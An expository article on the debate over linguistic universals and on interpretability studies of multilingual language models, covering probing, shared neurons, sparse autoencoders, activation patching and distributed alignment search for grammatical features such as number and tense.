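# What multilingual language models reveal about debates over linguistic universals

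## What is a linguistic universal, and what is a shared feature in a language model?

A linguistic universal is a property that all human languages share, or that appears in far more of them than would be expected by chance. Scholars have looked for such properties for centuries, and since the 1960s linguists have argued about where they come from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have recently become part of that argument. Many are trained on text in dozens of languages, and researchers often find that a model uses the same internal parts for, say, the plural in English and the plural in Spanish. Whether such a finding is a discovery about language itself depends on what "universal" means, and the word covers two separate claims.

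The hypothesis of universal grammar is that children are born with an endowment specific to language, which limits the grammars they can acquire. A separate claim is that languages follow common patterns, whatever the reason. These patterns are called typological universals, after typology, the branch of linguistics that classifies languages by their structure. Either claim could be true without the other. Children might have an innate grammar so permissive that the world's languages have little visibly in common. Or languages might all share a pattern simply because their speakers have the same vocal anatomy, the same limits on memory and much the same things to talk about.

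The phrase "universal grammar" has been used in two senses, which adds to the confusion. In 1788 James Beattie used it for the study of whatever all languages have in common, which is roughly what typologists study today. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, quotes Beattie with approval but uses the phrase for part of the mind that a child brings to learning.

### Universal grammar

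Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose work set the terms of this debate, regards a grammar as a system of rules that a speaker has internalised, mostly unconsciously. A child hears a finite, untidy sample of sentences and ends up with rules that cover indefinitely many new ones. Chomsky pictured a "language-acquisition device" that takes the sample as input and produces a grammar as output, and asked what the device must contain to produce the right one. In 1965 he answered that it has a number of intrinsic universals, which supply a schema that fixes the grammar's general form and some of its content in advance, and that experience fills in the rest.

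Chomsky spelled out a testable consequence of this, which is that a device with built-in universals can acquire only certain kinds of system. On the theory of the time, grammatical rules operate on phrases and ignore mere position in the string of words. English, for example, forms a question by moving an auxiliary verb in front of the subject, however long the subject is. The theory implied that no language could form its questions by reversing the sentence, swapping the odd-numbered words with the even-numbered ones, or putting a marker in the exact middle. An invented language with rules like these is called an impossible language, because its rules supposedly lie outside what humans can naturally acquire. Chomsky allowed that people might still master one as a puzzle, but expected them to go about it differently from ordinary language learning. This allowance is reasonable, but it makes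 the theory harder to test, because a person could master an impossible language without refuting the prediction.

The hypothesis has changed a lot since. By 1981 Chomsky was describing the child's initial state as a set of principles and parameters, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) likens to a super-recipe for making particular grammars. The principles hold for every language, and the parameters are open settings that the child fixes from what it hears. One candidate parameter is whether a verb comes before its object, as in English "scolded John", or after it, as in Japanese, where the order is "John scolded".

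In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) proposed a much smaller endowment. They distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes the systems for hearing, speaking and forming concepts, from a narrow one, which is the grammatical computation alone. They hypothesized that the narrow faculty contains only recursion, and that recursion is the only uniquely human part of the language faculty. A recursive procedure can apply to its own output. For example, any sentence can go inside "Mary thinks that ...", and the result can go inside it again, so there is no longest sentence.

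Linguists shrank universal grammar partly for evolutionary reasons. In *Generative Grammar and the Faculty of Language*, Chomsky, Gallego and Ott (2019) require it to be sparse enough to have emerged in what they believe was a single, recent and fairly sudden event. Linguists also changed their views about what needed a specifically linguistic explanation. Chomsky's *Three Factors in Language Design* (2005) attributes a speaker's language to genetic endowment, experience, and principles that are not specific to language, such as computational efficiency. The more these general principles explain, the less genetic endowment has to explain. In *Third Factors*, van der Hulst (2025) traces the shift from the earlier view that a "richly articulated" innate system works together with the language a child hears.

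In the 2019 version, the core of universal grammar is one operation, Merge. It takes two objects X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}. From "scolded" and "John" it makes {scolded, John}, and it can then combine that set with something else. A set has no order, so the words have no order at the level where the rules of grammar apply. They get one later, when a speaker has to pronounce the result.

Even in this reduced form, universal grammar still predicts that languages with rules that depend on counting words are impossible. In "Is the tall man who is from Italy happy?" the "is" at the front belongs to the main clause, although another "is" comes earlier in the corresponding statement, "The tall man who is from Italy is happy." But Chomsky and colleagues suggest that the difference between English and Japanese verb order is a matter of pronunciation and not of core grammar. If they are right,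 most of the word-order patterns that typologists have collected fall outside universal grammar and should not be counted as evidence for it.

### Typological universals

The modern study of those patterns goes back to a conference at Dobbs Ferry, New York, in April 1961. The linguist Joseph Greenberg brought to it a comparison of 30 languages, among them Basque, Yoruba, Turkish, Japanese, Maori and Quechua. From this and wider reading he drew 45 generalisations, many of them about the order of words and parts of words. Greenberg (1963), in *Universals of Language*, acknowledges that the sample consisted largely of languages he already knew something about or had a decent grammar of. He thought that a statement true of all 30 had a fair chance of holding everywhere, or nearly so, but warned readers not to take the relative frequencies literally. His method was inductive, generalising from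 many languages. A memoir of Greenberg published by the National Academies contrasts this with Chomsky's method, and adds that typologists explain their universals by function, that is, by the meanings people need to convey and the limits on what they can easily produce and understand.

Typologists sort universals by their logical form. An absolute universal holds for every language. Greenberg and the psychologists Charles Osgood and James Jenkins gave the example that all languages have vowels, though this is true only of spoken languages, since sign languages have none. A statistical universal can have exceptions, but far fewer than would be expected by chance. Nearly every spoken language has a nasal consonant such as m or n, and the only exceptions the three knew of were Quileute and a few neighbouring Salishan languages of North America.

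An implicational universal ties one property to another: if a language has this, it also has that. Greenberg's best-known case concerns prepositions and the genitive, the phrase that names a possessor. English has prepositions, which stand before their noun ("in the house"). Turkish has postpositions, which stand after it. Greenberg found that all 14 postpositional languages in the sample put the genitive before the thing possessed, on the pattern of "John's house", while the prepositional languages put it after, on the pattern of "the house of John". The one exception was Norwegian, so 29 languages out of 30 fitted. (Greenberg writes of 14 prepositional languages, but the accompanying table has 16, and only 16 brings the total to 30.)

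As the Norwegian case shows, a universal can be both implicational and statistical. Greenberg knew of no exceptions to some other implications. For example, a language with a dual, a special form for exactly two things, also has a plural, though many languages have a plural and no dual. Norwegian children evidently learn a language that goes against the genitive rule, which is a reason to distinguish such tendencies from supposed limits on what humans can learn. An invented language that breaks a typological tendency is implausible, but it need not be impossible, because people might still acquire it.

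This counting assumes that a genitive in Turkish and a genitive in Thai are the same kind of thing. Greenberg admitted that he identified such categories across languages mainly by their meaning, and that he set aside the search for formal criteria because it would have held up everything else. That was probably sensible in 1961, but it means that a typological universal depends partly on how the linguist defined the categories. Anyone who looks for "the plural" inside a language model faces the same problem.

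### Why languages might share a pattern

If the pattern is real, it could have come about in at least four ways. An innate constraint might rule out the alternatives, as universal grammar proposes, or the pattern might be easier to say, to understand or to learn. Greenberg, Osgood and Jenkins illustrate ease of speaking with consonants such as p and t, which tend to turn into b and d between vowels in very diverse languages. The vocal cords vibrate before and after the consonant, and speakers tend to keep them vibrating through it.

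Languages can also share properties because they inherited them from a common ancestor or borrowed them from their neighbours. Charles Hockett, in another chapter of Greenberg's volume, remarks that similar words for tea in many languages mean little, because such a word spreads easily, but that similar words for "mama" are more interesting. He also imagines every language except English dying out, which would make every fact about English a universal of living languages. Greenberg, Osgood and Jenkins note that every language with a lateral click also has a dental click and vice versa, but they treat this correlation as a single case because all the languages concerned are from one area in South Africa.

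Finally, people everywhere live in much the same world, with bodies, parents, tools and weather that they need to talk about. Osgood expected languages to distinguish finger from hand more reliably than upper arm from lower arm, reasoning that parts which move independently look like separate things. More generally, Osgood thought universals arise from human biology and psychology interacting with "a fundamentally common environment".

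The pattern behind the genitive rule reveals little about its cause by itself. A linguist who believes in parameters can explain it with one innate setting, "main word first", which puts the preposition before its noun phrase and the possessed noun before its possessor. A linguist who prefers ease of learning can reply that one ordering habit is easier to learn than two, whatever the learner's innate equipment. A historian of language can point out that prepositions often begin as possessed nouns. "Inside the house" is close to "the inside of the house", and when a noun like "inside" becomes a preposition, it stays in front. In a language that puts the possessor first, the same process produces a postposition. Common descent must also account for some of the agreement, since six of the 30 languages are Indo-European and the 29 successes are therefore not all independent. The shared world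 is the weakest explanation here, because it gives everyone a reason to talk about owners and places but hardly any reason to put one word before another.

The figure of 29 out of 30 fits all of the first three accounts. To choose among them, a researcher needs other kinds of evidence, such as data from unrelated language families, written records of language change, or observations of learners.

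Chomsky's general principles of efficiency may well be innate, but they are not specific to language, so they do not belong to universal grammar under the strict definition. This distinction matters more now that machines learn languages too, because a pattern that follows from efficient computation in general might also appear in a network, which has no human genes.

### What goes on inside a language model

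A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Unhappiness", for example, might be split into "un", "happi" and "ness". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, usually many millions or billions of numbers, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Some older models instead learn to fill in blanked-out words using the context on both sides, but the training principle is much the same.

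A language model doesn't have to be told what a noun is, but grammar still matters because it helps the model predict text. After "The keys to the cabinet", "are" is more likely than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular, because the verb's form has to match "keys". This matching of one word's form to another's is called agreement. A model that reliably gets such cases right must somehow retain the information that "keys" is plural. A monolingual model learns from text in one language, while a multilingual model learns from several with a single set of parameters. Nothing in the training objective requires the multilingual model to treat the English plural and the Spanish plural alike.

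The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on the lists for other tokens. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they differ from sentence to sentence, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

A feature is a direction in this activity that represents some property of the input. If h is the list of numbers at one token in one layer, and v is a direction, given as a list of the same length, the strength of the feature is the dot product h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + ... + hₙvₙ. If the strength is high whenever the subject is plural and low whenever it is singular, v is a candidate feature for plural number. A feature can also be a single unit, which is the case where v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else.

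One of the two main ways to check a candidate is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's activity. To test for grammatical number, for example, a researcher records h for a few thousand sentences labelled singular or plural, fits the classifier to most of them, and tests it on the rest. Fitting it on English and testing it on Spanish shows whether the model encodes number similarly in the two languages. However, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and removing such information would not change the model's output.

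An intervention deals with this by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the size and sign of the push, and then runs the remaining layers. If v carries grammatical number, a push towards the singular after "The keys to the cabinet" should move probability from "are" to "is". An equally large push in a random direction should not have this effect, and testing one helps rule out the possibility that the first push merely damaged the model.

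A shared feature has to pass both kinds of test in more than one language. The direction that responds to plural subjects in English must also respond to them in Spanish, and the push that turns "are" into "is" must also turn "están" into "está" after "Las llaves del armario". Passing only the probe is weaker evidence of a shared feature, so the conclusions an experiment supports depend on which tests it used.

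### From a network to a claim about language

A shared feature, even one that passes every test, is a fact about a trained network. Connecting it to universal grammar requires a further argument about how the network resembles a child. Like Chomsky's acquisition device, a language model takes in linguistic data and ends up with something like a grammar. If a model with no built-in grammar acquires a rule, then some learner can get that rule from that data without a language-specific endowment. Children may still learn it differently, particularly as large models train on far more words than any child hears. Also, a feature shared by English and Spanish forms while a model trains on both, whereas universal grammar is supposed to be in place before a child has learned any language. Most of the universal grammar hypothesis could be tested on children who only ever learn one language.

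The inference from shared features to typological universals has a different gap. English and Spanish both have a plural, and a model that uses one feature for both is economically encoding something already in its training text. That is no evidence about languages outside the text, and the languages with plenty of text are only a convenience sample. Implicational universals are even harder to infer because they concern which combinations of properties occur. A feature that responds to possessors in every language would not show whether languages with prepositions put the possessor after the noun.

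Neither claim, then, predicts anything about models without a further assumption. The table assumes that the network has no built-in grammar and, for typological universals, that one particular cause produces them. These seem to be the most natural assumptions.

| Claim | What it predicts about models | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Universal grammar | With only as much language as a child hears, the network should miss some rules that children acquire. It should have no special trouble with impossible languages. | Whether a network that does succeed learns as children do; on the thin version, most patterns of word order |
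| Typological universals, caused by ease of learning | Models should find implausible languages harder to learn than ones that follow the pattern. | Whether the same things are easy for networks and for people |
| Typological universals, caused by the shared world | Features for meanings should be shared more widely than features for purely formal grammar. | Why languages agree on matters of form, such as word order |
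| Typological universals, caused by descent or contact | Related or neighbouring languages should share more features than distant ones. | Why unrelated languages in different parts of the world agree |

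## Do multilingual models represent the same grammatical categories with the same features?

Researchers first looked for shared grammar in multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on text in 104 languages. It is an older kind of model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and its 110 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. Its training included no translations or grammar rules, so it could have learned 104 separate grammars. But engineers noticed that when they adapted mBERT to a task using examples in one language, it could often do the same task in others. The model evidently represented the languages in partly similar ways, though the similarity might have been in vocabulary and meaning rather than grammar.

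### Probing multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for sentence structure in mBERT's activity. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is attached to another. In "The old dog barked", for example, "the" and "old" are attached to "dog", which is attached to "barked". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "old" and "barked" are two apart. The probe is a matrix B, fitted so that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) is as close as possible to the tree distance between two words, where hᵢ and hⱼ are mBERT's activity at those words. The matrix picks out a small part of the activity, and researchers can test whether languages share that part by checking whether a matrix fitted to French also recovers trees in Finnish.

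Chi and colleagues had trees for 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. A probe trained and tested on the same language placed 77% of the links correctly on average. They compared this with two baselines, one that linked each word to the next and one that applied the probe to a copy of mBERT with randomised layers. The better baseline placed about 55% correctly. When they trained the probe on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh, it placed 70% correctly on average, which kept about seven tenths of the improvement over the baseline. This share varied widely between languages. It was 86% for Latvian but only about a third for Chinese.

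Chi and colleagues trained their probe on the shape of the trees, without the names of the relations in them. When they plotted the difference between mBERT's representations of each word and the word it depends on, pairs with the same relation still clustered together, whether they came from English or French. The clusters did not quite match the linguists' labels. Adjectives before the noun clustered separately from adjectives after it. Phrases that are neither subject nor object clustered with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects elsewhere. In an account for the Stanford AI Lab, Chi suggests that mBERT separates noun phrases by whether they come before or after the verb.

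Word position may therefore explain some of the apparent sharing of grammar, but probably not all of it. Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun did just as well on French adjectives that follow the noun. Chi and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods cannot show whether mBERT uses this structure.

*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021) studies the grammatical subject, a category that languages define differently. English treats both "the boy" in "the boy came" and "the man" in "the man saw the boy" as subjects. In Basque, "mutila" ("the boy") has the same ending in both sentences, while the word for "the man" takes a different one. Linguists call this pattern ergative. The team trained classifiers on mBERT's activity in 24 languages to tell subjects from objects, using only sentences that contain both. Applied across languages, the classifiers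 were right 82.6% of the time on average. When the team then tested them on verbs like "came", which have no object, classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu leaned towards the ergative pattern.

In mBERT, subjecthood is a matter of degree and depends on whether the noun names something living, on the noun's case and on whether the verb is passive. The model seems to have a common scale from typical doers to typical undergoers, with each language separating subjects from objects at its own point. The languages therefore share a representation, but it doesn't exactly match the category "subject".

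Haspelmath (2010) argues in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in cross-linguistic studies* that no grammatical category is exactly the same in two languages, because each language has its own criteria for membership. On this view, a term like "plural" applied to many languages is a comparative concept, a tool that typologists create to compare languages. For example, English has "three books" where Turkish has "üç kitap", literally "three book", so the Turkish plural covers a narrower range of phrases. Experiments on multilingual models mostly take their labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages that linguists have annotated according to one scheme, and using these labels means assuming the equivalence that Haspelmath denies.

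Not all typologists accept the distinction. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, replies that comparative concepts are simply categories that apply across languages. Whoever is right, the practical problem remains, because a probe finds whatever the labelled examples have in common. For the plural, this could be the idea of more than one thing, which would be a shared meaning rather than shared grammar. Phrases like "üç kitap" can help tell the two apart, since a feature for the meaning should respond to "kitap" here, while a feature for the grammatical form should not. Chi and colleagues found their clusters without using the names of the relations, which partly answers Haspelmath. But they did use the trees, and the annotation scheme is designed to give similar sentences similar trees in every language.

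### Looking for shared neurons

A probe that works in two languages may still rely on different parts of the model's activity in each. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, therefore asked which individual neurons encode a grammatical category. They studied 14 categories in 43 languages, using mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, a similar model with more training data. For each category and language, they trained a probe that could use only a subset of the neurons, and identified the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer. No dictionary word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

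On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, or 10 out of 50. Picking 50 at random for each language from the 768 neurons in a layer of mBERT would give an overlap of about three. The overlap varied widely between categories, and the table gives some examples.

| Category | Language pairs compared | Pairs with more overlap than chance, lowest and highest of the three models |
|---|---|---|
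| Number | 666 | 40–74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15–32% |
| Tense | 325 | 8–23% |
| Case | 300 | 10–18% |
| Aspect | 153 | 3–10% |
| Mood | 105 | 0–7% |

For most categories other than number, the majority of language pairs show no significant overlap. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap generally falls as a category has more values. This fits Haspelmath's objection quite well, since the 4 cases of German can hardly correspond one to one with the 15 or so of Finnish. Languages from the same branch of a family also tended to share more neurons, as did languages with more training text. The larger XLM-R shared fewer neurons between languages than the smaller one. Stańczak and colleagues conjecture that a small model has to reuse neurons to fit all the languages in, while a large one has room to keep the languages separate.

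De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, studied subject-verb agreement, again in mBERT and XLM-R. They ranked the neurons in a middle layer by how much each helped a classifier tell "The author smiles" from the ungrammatical "The author smile", and compared the top 100 in English, German, French, Russian and Hebrew. With short sentences like these, English and French shared 39 of their top 100 neurons in mBERT, compared with 13 expected by chance. Between three and ten neurons, depending on the model and sentence length, were in the top 100 for all five languages, when chance would almost certainly produce none. Hebrew, the only non-Indo-European language of the five, overlapped least with the others.

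A classifier using only the best of these neurons, in XLM-R, classified sentences with 64% accuracy on average, and did equally well in Italian, which was not used to select the neuron. But when de Varda and Marelli removed that neuron from the classifier's input and kept the rest of the layer, accuracy hardly changed in any language. In Hebrew, for example, it went from 83.0% to 83.3%. Many neurons evidently carry the same information about agreement. Because the shared information is not confined to the shared neurons, counting those neurons is a poor measure of how much two languages share.

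### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching off such a neuron would disturb the model's processing of all of these. Brinkmann and colleagues instead looked for directions in a model's activity, which can span many neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns, without grammatical labels, to represent another model's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock.

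The autoencoder starts with the list of numbers h at one token. It first encodes h by giving each of its units a strength

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where the list wᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned. Any unit with a negative score gets a strength of zero, and after training this applies to nearly all of them. The autoencoder then reconstructs h from the units that remain active:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ...

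Here vᵢ is the direction that belongs to unit i, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active unit in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose h has two numbers and the autoencoder has three units, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Let each wᵢ equal the corresponding direction, each bᵢ be −0.1 and c be zero. At the word "keys", h is (2.0, 0.1). The first unit's score is 1.9, the second's is zero and the third's is negative, so only the first unit is active. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.38 and the loss is 0.40. A perfect reconstruction would need strengths of 2.0 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. Its error would be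 zero, but its penalty, and therefore its loss, would be 0.42. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with one active unit. If that unit is active mostly at plural nouns, a researcher who looks through the examples will label it "plural".

The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low, as with the 1.9 where 2.0 would be more accurate. Some newer designs avoid this. A Gated autoencoder, the type that Brinkmann and colleagues used, determines which units are active separately from estimating their strengths. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest units and sets the rest to zero.

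### Are the features really in the model?

An autoencoder will always return some set of directions, so researchers need to test whether those directions reflect anything the model has learned. A common check is to have a second language model describe a direction from examples of text that activate it, then test whether the description predicts where else it will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, but it transforms its input consistently, so each word still produces a distinctive pattern that the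 autoencoder can find.

The units did differ in what they responded to. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one token or a few at every layer, whereas in the trained networks they responded to more varied tokens in later layers. This matters for grammar because a unit that responds to a single token cannot be a plural feature for both English and Arabic. It could look like one for English, French and Spanish, which all often mark the plural with the letter s, so evidence from languages with different scripts is stronger. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) also found that autoencoders from a trained Pythia model clearly outperformed those from an untrained one on most tests that use known labels, such as finding a single unit that tracks a given concept. Heap's result is therefore stronger evidence against the descriptions than against autoencoders themselves.

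Autoencoders also learn different features from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same model and the same data, varying only the random starting values. They paired the units of two autoencoders as closely as they could, and counted a pair as the same feature if the encoding directions and the reconstruction directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). By this standard, two large autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so any one run probably misses features that another would find.

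The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss some features, and that features in large ones often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. A small autoencoder might therefore have a single plural feature shared across languages, while a larger one has separate features for the English and Spanish plurals. If so, there is no single correct count of the features a model shares across languages.

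More training data reduces the instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even the smallest amount of data gave reasonably good reconstructions, so good reconstruction doesn't show that training again would produce the same features.

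The instability may be less damaging than it appears from these figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which were confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared in a second run only about a quarter of the time, because each run described the same plane with different directions. If real models behave like this, the subspace that represents the plural could be the same in every run, even though the individual directions within it differ.

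Researchers can also make the comparison between languages more reliable by using one autoencoder for all of them. Training it from a different random start would change the list of features for English and Arabic alike, so the choice of start is unlikely to make features look shared when they aren't. The exact percentage of shared features is much less reliable than the finding that some are shared.

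### The experiments with Llama and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues studied two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B's training text was over 90% English, whereas Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean and Turkish. The researchers used annotated sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies. For each language and each grammatical category annotated in at least six languages, they trained a probe on the middle layer's activations. They also trained a Gated autoencoder on the same layer of each model, with eight times as many units as the layer has dimensions.

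Brinkmann and colleagues then estimated how much each autoencoder feature influenced each probe. They multiplied the difference in the feature's strength between two contrasting inputs by the rate at which the probe's score changes as the feature gets stronger. A few features accounted for most of the influence, so the researchers kept the top 32 for each language and category value, such as past tense or feminine gender. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages.

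Languages shared up to half of the features that appeared in any of their lists. (For two lists of 32, half means about 21 in common.) One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The results were broadly the same for Llama and Aya, despite their very different training text.

A threshold of two languages is low, since Spanish and Portuguese alone could meet it. The method may also be biased. The autoencoders were trained on 250 million tokens of mainly English text, so they may have few units for distinctions that English lacks, and may represent other languages with units that suit English. Brinkmann and colleagues tested how well Llama still predicted text after they replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 is equivalent to removing the layer's activity, English scored 0.93, Turkish 0.85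 and Chinese 0.81. The autoencoder evidently works for Turkish and Chinese, but it loses more information in them, which could include features specific to those languages. Losing such features would make the languages look more alike than they are.

Brinkmann and colleagues went beyond counting the multilingual features in Llama by ablating them, which means removing their contribution from the model's activity. When they ablated all of these features, the accuracy of the probes fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. They also ranked the features by the number of languages in which each mattered and the size of its effect, and ablated only the top quarter. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 64%. Most of the damage therefore came from features that matter in many languages, which largely answers the worry about the low bar. The result also makes it unlikely that the features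 are mere word detectors of the kind that Heap and colleagues found in random networks, since the 23 languages are written in many different scripts.

Brinkmann and colleagues had selected the features for their influence on these probes, so removing them was bound to harm the probes. The result is informative because the harm came mainly from removing the multilingual features rather than the ones that mattered in a single language. But the ablation does not answer Haspelmath's objection, because the probes learned from the linguists' labels, and a feature for the idea of "several things" could support a plural probe in every language.

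The ablation also does not show that Llama relies on these features when it produces text, because the experiment in the paper measured the probes' performance. The project page of Brinkmann and colleagues nonetheless describes the result as a collapse in the model's own ability to predict grammatical forms.

The translation experiment does test the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate simple sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. For number, tense and gender they each picked one multilingual feature by hand, chosen because its activity was easy to interpret. As the model wrote each token of the translation, they set this feature to a multiple of the highest value they had seen it take in ordinary text. They then gave the finished translation back to the model, with no intervention this time, and checked whether the probe's verdict had changed, for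 example from present to past. (They left out gender in Turkish, which does not mark it.)

Changing a single feature often changed the grammar of the translation, though for some categories it often failed. The probe results for the other categories rarely changed, so the intervention was not simply damaging the text. This is the study's best evidence for shared features in the full sense, because one direction both responds to a category in several languages and changes it in the output. However, the evidence covers only four languages, three of them Indo-European languages of western Europe.

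Interventions with values far above the normal range sometimes made Llama produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to tune the strength separately for different categories and languages, so a direction can be shared without having the same effect everywhere. They noticed that some features with a strong influence on the probes had much less effect on what the model wrote. They suspect that representing a grammatical category and using it to produce a sentence are partly separate processes.

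## Do multilingual models apply grammar in different languages by the same mechanism?

A model can represent a grammatical feature the same way in two languages and still process it differently. Suppose activity along one direction is high after plural subjects in both English and Spanish. Later layers might use this direction to choose "are" in English, but choose "están" in Spanish from the plural article "las", without using the direction. A probe would still find the plural in both languages. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to show that the same parts of the model carry the information from the subject to the verb in both languages, or at least that the same change to the activity has the same effect in both.

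Early searches for a shared mechanism gave mixed results. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) examines an older type of network that reads one word at a time. These networks shared word classes such as noun and verb across languages to a moderate extent, but did not share grammatical relations at all. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Mueller, Xia and Linzen set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, and measured how far this moved the model towards a plural verb. They compared the 30 most influential neurons in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In XGLM, a model that continues a text, the languages shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance, but in mBERT they mostly did not.

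Chi and colleagues' probes recovered sentence trees across languages in mBERT, so the model had a common representation of syntax without using the same neurons for each language. But de Varda and Marelli's results showed that counts of shared neurons can mislead.

### How the subject's number reaches the verb

The layers of a modern language model contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward neurons, which then work on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's state, which is a list of numbers.

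To find out which parts of a model matter for subject-verb agreement, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, copy one part's output from one run into the other, and check whether the predicted verb changes. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) applies this method to Google's Gemma 2B in English and Spanish, using sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 had a large effect. It writes the subject's number as a single direction in the model's internal state at the last token. A few feed-forward neurons then read that direction, and the most important one promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

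Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. This switched Gemma's predictions from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish predictions only when the subject was plural. In the Spanish circuit, feed-forward neurons in layer 17 also contributed more than in the English one, and some of them seem to be specific to languages other than English.

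Circuits can differ more when languages have different grammatical requirements. English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese does not. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2-0.5B sentences such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also ...", which in Chinese are completed by repeating the verb unchanged. Qwen used the same attention heads to copy the verb in both languages. In English, it also used a head that promotes past-tense forms and feed-forward layers that help supply the ending. The past-tense head was rarely active in Chinese.

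These experiments suggest a shared core with additions for particular languages, but each covers only two languages. Tracing a circuit by hand in fifteen languages would be slow, so researchers have looked for a test they can automate.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced such a test, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It needs pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". One sentence is the base and the other is the source. Let b be the model's state at some position and layer when it reads the base, and s the state at the same place when it reads the source. The method learns a direction a, of length 1, and replaces b with

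b + (a·s − a·b)a.

Here a·b is the base's value along the direction a, and a·s is the source's. The formula replaces the first value with the second. If a encodes grammatical number, the model should now continue the singular sentence with "are".

Suppose that the state consists of only two numbers, with b = (2, 1), s = (−1, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then a·b = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and a·s = −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6. The difference is 0.6, so the new state is

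(2, 1) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.36, 1.48).

The swap changes the base only along a. The new state's value along a is 2.6, the same as the source's. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), the new state's value is −1.888 + 0.888 = −1, which matches the base's value of −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 and not the source's value of 3.2.

The direction a starts out random. The researcher keeps the model's parameters fixed, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts a to reduce −log p, where p is the probability that the altered model assigns to the source's verb. The original version of the method can also swap along several directions at once. It rotates the state so that those directions line up with coordinate axes, swaps the values along those axes, and rotates back.

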